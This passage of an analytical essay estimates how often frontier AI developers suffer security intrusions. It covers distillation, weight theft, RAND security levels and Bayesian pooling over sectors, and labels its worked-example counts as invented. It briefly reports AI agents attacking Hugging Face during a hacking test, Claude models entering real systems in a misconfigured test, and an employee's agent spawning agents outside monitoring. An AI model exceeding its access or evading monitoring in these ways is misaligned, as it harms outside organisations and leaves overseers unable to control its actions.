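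Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It may violate the terms of service, but it isn't an intrusion, because the distiller sends the model questions through the public interface, as a customer would. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have carried out distillation attacks since February 2026. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and China rejected the accusation.

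In 2026 AI developers' own models also broke into other organizations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because the intrusion was at Hugging Face, which does not train frontier models, it adds nothing to the count for OpenAI or for AI developers as a group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in a misconfigured test, got into real computer systems. These incidents don't add to the developers' count either. In the Chinese state campaign of September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and got into a few, but those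 were intrusions at the targets, not at Anthropic.

Governments worry most about the theft of *model weights*, the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The contractors in the April 2026 case at Anthropic took none, and the December 2026 press reports on the labs' security are about how exposed the weights are. Even if every theft became public, zero thefts in 48 company-years would be compatible with an annual chance of up to 7.4% per company, and thefts may stay secret. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and later led the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a February 2024 talk that he expected state hackers had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, though he cited no case.

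### Do the same intruders want what they hold?

CrowdStrike's June 2026 report attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to hackers linked to China. It names five such groups that targeted technology more than any other industry. CrowdStrike thinks they want intellectual property, access to the victims' customers and, probably, AI capabilities. The 58% is a share of intrusions, not a rate, but the figures still place AI developers in a sector that state hackers favor. The Senate inquiry likewise attributed to China all 20 of the state-linked intrusions it found at defense contractors.

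The developers clearly expect spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes these and other measures from a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it. Constantin's list of recent cases also includes a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which would not appear in a count of computer intrusions. However, a company that expects to be valued at $1 trillion would take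 precautions even if attacks were rare.

The strongest objection to treating AI developers as exchangeable with these firms is that their secrets are easier to use once stolen. Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, but China still had to build an aircraft. Someone who steals model weights needs only computers to run them, and gets much of what the developer spent billions to create. This is a reason to expect more attacks on AI developers than on firms whose stolen designs must still be manufactured.

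A second difference points the other way. A rival can learn a good deal from an AI model without a break-in, by distilling its answers to questions, but cannot learn a missile's design this way. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment, Anthropic argues that customer checks and measures against distillation make the legitimate routes more expensive, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

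Algorithmic know-how is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who learned a year's worth of these methods could match the results of roughly three times as many computers. The paper identifies 44 ways such knowledge can leak, and the experts consulted for it rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A careless conversation at a conference may be as useful to an attacker as a break-in, but it would not appear in a count of intrusions.

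The developers also differ among themselves. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so thieves have less to gain there than at Anthropic. Still, the exchangeability assumption mostly holds because the attackers overlap heavily across the four sectors. The main doubt is whether they try harder at AI developers.

### Are their defenses comparable?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level corresponds to a class of attackers, and a firm reaches the level if it can keep those attackers out. Ladish explained the scale in plain terms:

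| Level | Attackers the firm can keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals who attack at random |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups without a state behind them, such as Lapsus$ |
| 4 | Most states with moderate resources, and leading states to which the firm is a low priority |
| 5 | Leading states that badly want what the firm has |

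The know-how levels follow the same pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a normal company could meet level 3 with an insider-threat program, separated networks and supplier checks. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities, staff vetted to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, and some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

Ladish guessed in 2024 that most AI labs were between levels 2 and 3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are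 not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. It added that it limits what it publishes about its controls so that attackers cannot exploit the information, according to the Reuters account in Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and pointed to several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

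Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to the precise level, since an outside assessor can easily miss a control that the firm keeps secret. But it does not rebut the broader finding, which Anthropic has itself conceded. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that most attackers would find its best-protected weights hard to steal, except for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. In August it repeated that these were outside the scope of its protections and argued that no frontier developer could stop them. The August assessment lists ten controls, such as two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot judge how well those six work. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company falls short even of the narrower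 standard it set itself.

Comparing defenses would require ratings for the other sectors, and the December reports rate only two AI developers. Past break-ins are a rough substitute. In 2022 Lapsus$, Ladish's example of a group that level 3 should stop, got into Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft. State hackers got into the US Transportation Command's contractors at least 20 times in a year. So at those times, some of the world's richest technology firms and the military's shipping companies also fell short of the standard that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly miss. This evidence makes the premise plausible, though it compares AI developers in 2026 with other firms as they were years earlier.

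The exchangeability assumption is weaker for contractors that do classified work. Rosen thinks that AI companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which would slow the development of new models. Ladish guessed that full protection against leading states would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and argued that a company that spent this much would fall behind those that did not. A contractor on a secret aircraft program has less reason to accept weaker security to keep up with competitors, since the government requires the isolation and pays for much of it.

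### Do as many of their intrusions come to light?

Two known cases suggest that intrusions at AI developers surface late or by accident. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI from a newspaper more than a year later. Anthropic acted within 90 minutes of learning that the contractors had a key, but they had already had access for weeks. rud.is also describes an employee's AI agent at Anthropic that launched other agents outside the company's monitoring, on computers with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. No intruder was involved, but an intruder on the same computers who deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed.

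State hackers are particularly hard to detect. Ladish argues that most of their attacks go undetected, because most names on leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency never appear in public breach reports. This applies to all four sectors, but it would not matter for pooling if the same share of attacks surfaced in each.

AI developers have had fewer channels for reporting intrusions than defense contractors. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank work on AI security by importance, and sharing information about incidents came second. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defined a "critical safety incident" to include the unauthorized removal of a model's weights. That part of the definition would not cover an intruder who read a lab's internal messages, as the hacker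 did at OpenAI.

Outsiders may also hear more about AI developers. Reporters follow them closely, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the contractors' misuse of a key, although it lost no weights or customer data. Few defense contractors would announce such an event. So AI developers may reveal a larger share of their minor incidents and a smaller share of successful espionage.

Suppose, in the worked example with its invented counts, that half of all intrusions in every sector become known. Each long record then counts as 50 firm-years, the true rates are double the known ones, and the population of sector rates becomes Gamma(6, 25) with a mean of 0.24. The AI developers' 20 firm-years count as 10, so their estimated rate is 7/(25 + 10) = 0.20. This is twice the earlier 0.10 because it includes secret intrusions. It corresponds to an annual compromise probability of 18.1%, or 17.9% when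 averaged over the whole posterior.

The next table keeps the other sectors at a half and changes only the AI developers' share.

| Share of AI developers' intrusions that become known | Rate from their own record alone | Pooled rate | Annual compromise probability at the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.156 | 14.4% |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.200 | 18.1% |
| A quarter | 0.20 | 0.233 | 20.8% |
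| A tenth | 0.50 | 0.259 | 22.8% |

If developers disclose a quarter of their intrusions instead of half, the estimate from their own record doubles, but the pooled rate rises by only a sixth. The more intrusions they hide, the less weight their record gets in the formula, and the pooled estimate moves toward the rate in the other sectors.

Errors about the share of intrusions that the other sectors reveal change the estimate more. If the AI developers reveal half of their intrusions and the three other sectors only a quarter, the population distribution becomes Gamma(6, 12.5) and the AI developers' pooled rate rises to 0.311 intrusions a year, a 26.7% annual chance of at least one. An analyst with limited time would therefore learn more by measuring unreported intrusions at chipmakers and technology firms than at AI developers.

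Unequal detection also affects whether to expect a higher intrusion rate at AI developers than at the other firms. If attackers try harder at AI developers but fewer of the break-ins become known, the rate of known intrusions could be higher or lower than elsewhere, and an analyst might reasonably have no expectation either way. For all intrusions, including those that stay secret, the attackers' greater effort is a clear reason to expect a higher rate. Exchangeability is therefore easier to defend for known intrusions than for all intrusions, although the rate of all intrusions matters more.

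### Is the rate steady?

These companies have changed considerably. According to Ladish, Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen people on its security team by early 2024. It has since built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, including some cut off from outside networks, and plans to move the systems that run its models into isolated environments. The models are worth far more to a thief than they were in 2022. Anthropic also expects attackers to gain on defenders because new computing sites come from many suppliers with uneven security, which gives attackers more ways in, and because models are getting better at hacking faster than defenses mature.

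Reports from 2026 support the concern about AI-assisted hacking. Hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. CyberScoop reports that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used AI agents for nearly all of the work in one attack, collecting over 2,100 access tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. CrowdStrike measured a 38% increase in activity by China-linked hackers in 2025, and found that sellers of stolen access advertised entry to 277 technology companies, nearly 30% more than a year earlier.

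A trend that affects every sector makes the forecast wrong but does not violate exchangeability, because it gives no reason to rank one sector above another. Cyentia's estimates for a typical firm imply that the rate grew about 9% a year between 2008 and 2024. Suppose rates grew this fast in all four sectors of the worked example, and that the three long records each cover ten firms over ten years. Twelve intrusions in the defense record then imply a rate of 0.19 for the coming year instead of 0.12. For the AI developers, the pooled rate rises from 0.10 to 0.145, and the annual compromise probability rises from 9.5% to about 13.5%.

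A trend at AI developers alone breaks exchangeability in a different way, because their past rates differ from their future one. Suppose only the AI developers' rate has been growing, by 50% a year, and Gamma(6, 50) describes what an analyst expects for the coming year. The latest year of their record then counts as 1/1.5 of a year at next year's rate, the year before as 1/1.5², and so on. Four years add up to 1.6, so five firms supply about eight firm-years instead of 20. Their rate becomes 7/58 = 0.121, or about 11% a year. The change is modest because the model already gave most of the weight to the other sectors, but the analyst must accept that those sectors' rates are a good guide to the AI developers' future rate even though they were not a good guide to their past rates.

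Better defenses could lower the rate. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether defenses or attackers have improved faster. The AI developers' own record is too short to settle the question, because every growth rate considered here fits one intrusion in 20 firm-years about equally well.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the American disclosure rule for listed companies now applies to it. More known intrusions at Anthropic in 2027 could mean that attackers are succeeding more often, or only that the company has to report them.

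### Are they a separate group?

Google, Microsoft and Meta train frontier models and are also large technology firms. If an analyst puts them in both groups, their intrusions are counted twice, and the model treats the two counts as independent evidence. In the worked example, if three of the five AI developers were these companies, 12 of the AI developers' 20 firm-years would also be among the technology firms' 100. The AI developers' own record would then help set the common mean toward which the model moves their estimate.

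The intrusion rate in the real record depends on whether Microsoft is included. Suppose that Microsoft is one of the 12 companies with a frontier safety framework, and that each has four years of history. Without Microsoft, the two break-ins at OpenAI and the one at Mistral make three known intrusions in 44 firm-years, a rate of 0.07. With Microsoft, the state intrusions it disclosed in July 2023 and January 2024 bring the total to five in 48 firm-years, a rate of 0.10. Both rates are minimums, since they come from well-known cases and not from a search of every company's history.

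An analyst could use the laboratory instead of the whole company as the unit. Meta's restricted building suggests that at least one laboratory has its own physical defenses. But a laboratory inside a large company may still share its email, login systems and office network, and an attacker who gets into these may have little left to do to reach the laboratory. The Russian group that read Microsoft executives' email could learn about AI without attacking an AI laboratory.

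Clearly separate companies overlap too. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and competes with all three, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, another rival developer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An intruder at one of these suppliers might also reach Anthropic's systems. The intrusion rates of AI developers and technology firms may therefore rise and fall together, while those of defense contractors and chipmakers do not. As with the chipmakers and technology firms that share suppliers, this would break exchangeability even if every sector had the same expected rate.

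A fixed rule that assigns each firm-year to one group solves the double counting. It does not account for the shared suppliers, which would require a model that links some sectors' rates more closely than others.

### Which sector is the best guide?

Defense contractors are the best guide to who attacks frontier AI developers. Both groups attract state hackers looking for strategically valuable technology, and both can be reached through weaker suppliers. Thieves got the F-35 designs through less secure companies in the program, much as the contractors who misused Anthropic's models gained access through its data suppliers. The businesses also overlap. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department in 2025 and worked with the national nuclear laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. It later lost a government contract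 in a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*, and OpenAI then won it. Anthropic also offers a version of Claude on classified government networks to users with security clearances.

The case against comparing AI developers with defense contractors is that contractors work under different rules, which clearly affect the count of intrusions. Contractors must report incidents to the government, which raises the number known to authorities. Those with classified programs use isolated networks and vetted staff, whereas AI developers are still testing such arrangements and serve millions of users over the internet. The category is also very mixed, and a freight airline that carries troops is weak evidence about a company that trains models. A count restricted to firms that develop secret technology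 would be a much better match, but no public source provides one.

Like AI developers, chipmakers hold designs and methods that took years and billions of dollars to develop, and that a rival country wants in order to catch up. Firms in either sector usually don't have to announce the theft of such secrets, and the intrusion at the chipmaker NXP stayed out of the news for years, so firms in the two sectors may keep a similar share of their intrusions secret.

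However, a stolen chip design is harder to use than stolen model weights. Weights run on computers that anyone can rent, while making the chip requires a factory, and the most advanced factories are few and belong to well-known companies. If attackers weigh effort against reward, this makes AI developers more attractive targets, and an analyst who accepts the argument would expect a higher intrusion rate for them than for chipmakers. Chipmakers also have the thinnest real record of the three sectors, so their count in the worked example, 6 intrusions in 100 firm-years, would be the hardest to replace with real data.

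Large technology firms are the closest match in daily operations. They use the same cloud services and open-source packages as AI developers, and they hire from the same pool of engineers. Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team in 2024, had come from Google. They also share risks such as the TanStack and Axios compromises, which could have reached any company whose programmers downloaded the packages. An AI developer that lists on a stock market also has the same duty to disclose as its larger competitors.

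AI developers such as Anthropic are smaller and younger than the biggest technology firms. Cyentia found incidents much more likely at organizations with revenue above $100 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The biggest technology firms also run email, advertising, shopping and phone businesses, each with its own weak points and customers to notify after a breach. Many of their known intrusions would have no equivalent at a company that mainly trains and sells models. On the other hand, Anthropic's security team was two people working part time in 2022, when Google had been building its defenses against state hackers for more than a decade.

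## How the choice of grouping changes the annual probability

AI developers face attackers similar to those of defense contractors, but they work in ways similar to technology firms. An analyst who estimates their intrusion rate from defense contractors alone therefore gets a different answer from one who uses only technology firms. This is an example of the *reference class problem*, in which the probability of an event can depend on the group used to calculate it, and any single case belongs to many groups. Anthropic is a software company, a government supplier, a firm founded in 2021 and a firm with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and each of these groups has its own intrusion rate.

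In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. For AI developers, narrowness and reliability conflict. The narrowest group is the developers themselves, but in the worked example they have one intrusion in 20 firm-years, which is too little data for a reliable rate. Every group with a longer record includes firms that do not train frontier models.

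Switching to Bayesian statistics does not stop the probability from depending on how firms are grouped. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that several definitions of probability have their own version of this problem, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief, although philosophers usually present it as an objection to defining probability as a frequency. He suggests that probabilities are always conditional, so there is one chance of a break-in given that a firm is a chipmaker and another given that it is a software company, and neither is simply *the* chance. He concedes that someone who has to act must still decide which one to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise locates the difficulty in deciding which objective facts should constrain a person's degree of belief.

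### Nine estimates from the same counts

The table shows the worked example, whose counts are invented, under nine groupings. For the partially pooled rows, α and β again match the mean and variance of the other sectors' rates.

| Sectors pooled with the AI developers | Pooling | AI developers' rate | Annual compromise probability | 95% interval for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.050 | 4.9% | 0.1% to 24.3% |
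| Chipmakers | Complete | 0.058 | 5.7% | 2.3% to 11.3% |
| Defense contractors | Complete | 0.108 | 10.3% | 5.6% to 16.9% |
| Large technology firms | Complete | 0.158 | 14.6% | 9.1% to 21.9% |
| All three | Complete | 0.116 | 10.9% | 7.8% to 14.7% |
| Defense and chipmakers | Partial | 0.083 | 8.0% | 3.9% to 13.3% |
| Chipmakers and technology | Partial | 0.085 | 8.1% | 2.0% to 17.8% |
| Defense and technology | Partial | 0.146 | 13.6% | 10.9% to 16.5% |
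| All three | Partial | 0.100 | 9.5% | 3.9% to 17.0% |

No row pools partially with a single sector, because one observed rate cannot show how much sectors differ.

The highest estimate is three times the lowest. The intervals don't reflect this difference because each is calculated as if its grouping were correct. Complete pooling with chipmakers gives an estimate of 5.7%, with an interval that ends at 11.3%. Pooling with technology firms gives 14.6%, with an interval that starts at 9.1%. Each interval excludes the other estimate, so a board that saw only one of these rows would think the data had ruled out the other.

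The gap widens over a longer period. At a constant annual rate λ, the chance that a developer has at least one known intrusion in five years is 1 − e^(−5λ). Complete pooling with chipmakers gives 1 − e^(−0.29), or about 25%, and complete pooling with technology firms gives 1 − e^(−0.79), or about 55%.

### Why defense and technology firms give 13.6%

Partial pooling with defense contractors and technology firms gives an estimate close to the top of the range, although the AI developers' own record is the lowest of the four. The two sectors have rates of 0.12 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.15. Each is 0.03 from the mean, so the squared distances add up to 0.0018, and dividing by one (the number of sectors minus one) leaves 0.0018 as the variance. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.15/100 = 0.0015. The difference, 0.0003, is the estimated variance of the true rates. Then β = 0.15/0.0003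 = 500 and α = 0.15 × 500 = 75, and the AI developers' rate is

(75 + 1) / (500 + 20) = 0.146

The developers' own record gets a weight of 20/520, or 3.8%, so it barely affects the estimate. Their annual compromise probability would be 13.4% with no intrusions in 20 firm-years and 14.2% with five. Complete pooling of the same three groups, with 31 intrusions in 220 firm-years, gives 13.1%, which is closer to the developers' own rate, so the supposedly more cautious method borrows more than complete pooling does.

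The interval for this row, 10.9% to 16.5%, is also the narrowest in the table. A β of 500 gives the common mean the weight of 500 firm-years of observation, but the two sectors have only 200 between them. The formula also treats α and β as exact, so this interval understates the uncertainty.

With only two sectors, β depends heavily on chance. If the technology firms had had 24 intrusions instead of 18, the two sectors would look less alike and β would fall to about 33. The AI developers' annual compromise probability would then *drop* to 12.2%, because their own record would get more weight. If the technology firms had had 17, the observed variance would be smaller than chance alone would produce, and the analyst would set the spread to zero.

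When a variance is estimated from two groups, the upper end of its 95% interval is more than 5,000 times the lower end, compared with 146 times for three groups. If the true sector rates came from a Gamma(6, 50) distribution, an analyst would estimate zero spread between sectors about 44% of the time with two sectors and 28% of the time with three.

Putting a prior on the spread partly corrects this. If β can be 10, 50 or 200, each with a prior probability of one third, and the common mean is fixed at the average of the sectors used, the estimates become 11.9% for defense and technology, 9.2% for chipmakers and technology, 7.8% for defense and chipmakers, and 9.7% for all three. The 13.6% estimate falls the most because the prior excludes a β of 500.

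### Splitting and merging sectors

After choosing which firms to include, an analyst must decide how to divide them into sectors, usually by industry code or habit. This choice can change the estimated annual probability even though the firms and their intrusions stay the same. In the following table, the other three sectors together always have 36 intrusions in 300 firm-years, and only the boundaries between them change. Where sectors have records of different lengths, the chance variance is an average across them.

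| Division of the other firms | Sector rates | β | AI developers' annual compromise probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sectors, as before | 0.12, 0.06, 0.18 | 50 | 9.5% |
| Defense merged with technology | 0.15, 0.06 | 32 | 8.0% |
| Defense merged with chipmakers | 0.09, 0.18 | 44 | 10.2% |
| Chipmakers merged with technology | 0.12, 0.12 | no limit | 11.3% |
| Technology split into two equal halves | 0.12, 0.06, 0.18, 0.18 | 106 | 11.4% |

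Merging chipmakers with technology firms is natural, and many stock indexes do it. In the example, the merged sector happens to have exactly the same rate as the defense contractors. The estimated spread between sectors is then zero, so the model gives the AI developers' record no weight. The large difference between chipmakers and technology firms remains, but it is now within a sector, where this two-level model can't represent it.

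The split in the last row adds no information either. Dividing technology firms into software and hardware companies with identical rates, for example, makes them count as two of four sectors in the common mean instead of one of three. It also makes the sectors look more alike, so the model pulls the AI developers' rate more strongly toward a higher mean.

Complete pooling does not have this weakness, since it gives 10.9% however the analyst divides the other 300 firm-years. In partial pooling, an analyst can avoid the weakness by adding a level to the model that treats the halves as subgroups of one sector. Software and hardware firms then share a technology mean, which counts only once toward the overall mean. This works only if the analyst already knows that the two halves belong together, which is itself a judgment about grouping.

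### Groups chosen after seeing the counts

All of these estimates are arithmetically correct, so someone who wants a low number can pool with chipmakers, someone who wants a high one can pool with technology firms, and either can find a respectable reason afterward. This selection can also happen in good faith. Suppose the three other sectors each had a true rate of 0.12 intrusions per firm-year and were observed for 100 firm-years. By chance alone, the lowest of the three counts would average about 9 and the highest about 15. An analyst who looked at the counts and then judged the safest-looking sector "most comparable" would understate the rate by about a quarter on average.

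Lawyers have run into this problem because each side in a trial can pick the group that suits it. A University of Kent blog post describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to compare groups with a model selection criterion, mainly Akaike's information criterion (AIC), and suggests that this would at least make the choice consistent. A model's AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted quantities and L is the highest probability the model can give the data. Lower scores are better, and each additional rate adds 2 to the score, so it has to improve the fit by enough to offset that.

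There are 15 ways to sort the four sectors into groups that share a rate. In the worked example, the grouping with the best AIC pairs AI developers with chipmakers and defense contractors with technology firms, which gives the AI developers an annual compromise probability of 5.7%. But six of the 15 groupings are within two AIC points of the best, and by a common rule of thumb a difference that small hardly distinguishes two models. The estimates for AI developers from those six groupings range from 4.9% to 13.1%.

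If the AI developers had suffered two intrusions instead of one, the best grouping would put them with defense contractors and technology firms, though only by about a hundredth of a point. Their estimated annual probability would then be 13.5%. The second intrusion would more than double the estimate, mostly by changing which firms the developers are grouped with.

AIC is designed for large samples, and there are only four counts here. A more basic problem is that grouping by AIC is circular. It puts AI developers with chipmakers because both have low counts, then uses the chipmakers' low count as evidence that the AI developers' rate is low. The exchangeability judgment avoids this because it is made before looking at the counts. Cheng's proposal seems better suited to choosing among groups with hundreds of cases each, where one case barely affects which group is chosen.

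A simpler safeguard is to write down the grouping before collecting counts, and to publish the estimates from the rejected groupings alongside those from the chosen one. Readers could then see how much the estimates depend on the grouping, though this would not make the chosen grouping correct.

### Real multiples by industry and size

Cyentia Institute's 2025 study, which models the yearly chance of a publicly known incident, provides real figures for the same exercise. An appendix gives multiples of the median by industry and by annual revenue. The last column below multiplies each by 9.3%, the study's estimate for a typical firm in 2024. These figures cover every kind of cyber incident, so only their ratios are relevant to the choice of grouping.

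| Group | Multiple of the median | Yearly chance of an incident if the median is 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.55 | 14.4% |
| Professional services | 1.50 | 14.0% |
| Manufacturing | 1.03 | 9.6% |
| Revenue of $10–100 million | 0.67 | 6.2% |
| Revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7.4% |
| Revenue of $1–10 billion | 1.20 | 11.2% |
| Revenue of $10–100 billion | 2.49 | 23.2% |
| Revenue above $100 billion | 3.46 | 32.2% |

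The industry is the easier choice. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing for a stock market listing, gives its industry code as 7372, packaged software. Cyentia uses different codes, which put software publishers in the information sector. Classifying Anthropic mainly as a research laboratory would move it to professional services, but the two sectors' multiples are nearly the same. Grouping it with chipmakers, under manufacturing, lowers the annual probability by a third.

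Grouping by size is harder because Anthropic has grown so fast. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a news report, gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, which puts it in a higher tier each year. It moved up again in 2026, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In three years its multiple rose from 0.67 to 2.49 and its yearly chance of an incident rose from 6.2% to 23.2%, although its industry did not change.

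An analyst who uses the last full year of accounts, as is usual, would put Anthropic in the $1–10 billion tier and halve the estimate. The company also reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that the run rate is 13 times the usage fees of the last 28 days plus 12 times the monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can raise it quickly. It rose by about 14% in October. Two more months like that would take it past $100 billion and into the top tier, although the company warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Booked revenue for 2026 would still be in the tier below.

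OpenAI belongs in the same tier for 2026, since its revenue in the third quarter alone was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies calculate revenue differently, but the tier is wide enough that this doesn't affect their grouping. Google, Microsoft and Meta are all above $100 billion. The AI developers that the worked example treats as one sector would therefore fall into several of Cyentia's size groups.

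Some of the jump between tiers arises because the study divides a continuous quantity into bands. A firm with $9.9 billion in revenue gets a multiple of 1.20, and one with $10.1 billion gets 2.49. If each multiple applies to the middle of its tier on a logarithmic scale, a smooth curve through the two gives about 1.7 at $10 billion. Treating revenue as a covariate removes the sudden jump, but it still assumes that a company that multiplied its revenue a hundredfold in two years has as many incidents as one that took decades to reach the same size. The older company probably has more subsidiaries, old systems and customers to notify. On the other hand, Cyentia finds that attacks through trusted outside suppliers fall disproportionately on larger organizations, and the contractors who misused Anthropic's models came in through a supplier.

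The size effect also depends on the denominator. The appendix counts only organizations in the incident database, while elsewhere in the study Cyentia counts all firms in each revenue tier, using Dun & Bradstreet registry data. With all firms counted, the 2024 figure is 2.1 for revenue of $10–100 million and 77 for $10–100 billion, a ratio of about 37. The appendix gives a ratio of 3.7 for the same tiers. Its method makes small firms look much riskier than they are, because most of them never appear in the database. If an AI developer grows from the lower tier to the higher one, its relative risk therefore rises by a factor of about 4 or 37, depending on which firms are counted.

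The baseline is also uncertain. Each list of multiples seems to be scaled to the median of its own categories, not to the median organization as the captions state, because the two middle values in each list average exactly 1.00 (0.97 and 1.03 for industries, 0.80 and 1.20 for revenue). Most organizations with incidents are small, so the median organization is probably in one of the two lowest revenue tiers, where the multiple is 0.60 or 0.67 rather than 1.00. If so, multiplying 9.3% by the revenue multiples understates the probability for large firms.

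Anthropic is an information company with revenue of $10–100 billion, so it belongs to both groups. Multiplying the two groups' multiples is right only if size has the same effect in every industry and neither multiple already includes part of the other. Under those assumptions, the combined multiple is 1.55 × 2.49 = 3.86, which gives a yearly chance of 36%. However, the information sector may have a high multiple partly because it contains many large companies, in which case the product counts their size twice. The study does not publish a figure for large information companies alone, and that group would contain few firms.

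Cyentia's chart of recent annual probabilities puts manufacturing (11.2%) above information (8.4%), while the appendix puts information higher. The chart is the better guide for forecasting next year, because the study describes information as still elevated but well below its peak. Grouping AI developers with chipmakers instead of information firms raises the estimate by a third with the chart's figures and lowers it by a third with the appendix's, so the estimate depends on the choice of period as well as industry.

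### What partial pooling cures

Partial pooling limits the error from including a sector that is clearly unlike the others. Suppose the analyst adds hospitals to the worked example, with an invented 40 intrusions in 100 firm-years. With complete pooling, this raises the AI developers' annual compromise probability from 10.9% to 16.8%. With partial pooling, the hospitals raise the common mean to 0.19, but they also widen the spread of rates across groups so much that β falls from 50 to about 9. The AI developers' estimate then depends mostly on their own record, and it falls from 9.5% to 8.9%.

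The method does not offer the same protection against an irrelevant sector with a typical intrusion rate. Suppose the analyst adds supermarkets instead, with 12 intrusions in 100 firm-years. The common mean stays at 0.12, but the sectors now look more alike, so β doubles to 100 and the AI developers' estimate rises to 10.2%. The estimate now depends less on the AI developers' own record. The model uses only the counts, which don't reflect that supermarkets have no model weights to steal.

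The choice of sectors matters about as much under partial pooling as under complete pooling. Across the three possible pairs of sectors, complete pooling gives the AI developers 8.3%, 10.7% and 13.1%, and partial pooling gives 8.0%, 8.1% and 13.6%, a slightly wider range. The three-value prior narrows the range to between 7.8% and 11.9%. The formula treats all included sectors alike, so it cannot represent that one resembles AI developers more than the others do. Mixture models loosen this restriction by letting a group belong partly to one population and partly to another.

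*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many forecasts at once, although they cannot settle the probability for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of clients can check whether its forecasts match the actual frequency of intrusions among software companies, among companies with revenue above $10 billion, and among companies that are both, and correct them where they don't. No finite amount of data would let it check every possible group, but it can check the groups that matter to it. A forecaster with a dozen AI developers and a handful of known intrusions has too little data to do the same.

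## Models that let a group borrow less, and checks on their predictions

The shrinkage weight in ordinary partial pooling does not depend on how many intrusions a sector had. In the worked example, whose counts are invented, AI developers have one known intrusion in 20 firm-years, and the common mean has a weight of 71% in their estimate. With eight known intrusions, the weight would still be 71%, and pooling would cut their rate from 0.40 to (6 + 8)/(50 + 20) = 0.20, even though eight intrusions would be good evidence that AI developers are unlike the other firms.

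### A sector that may or may not share

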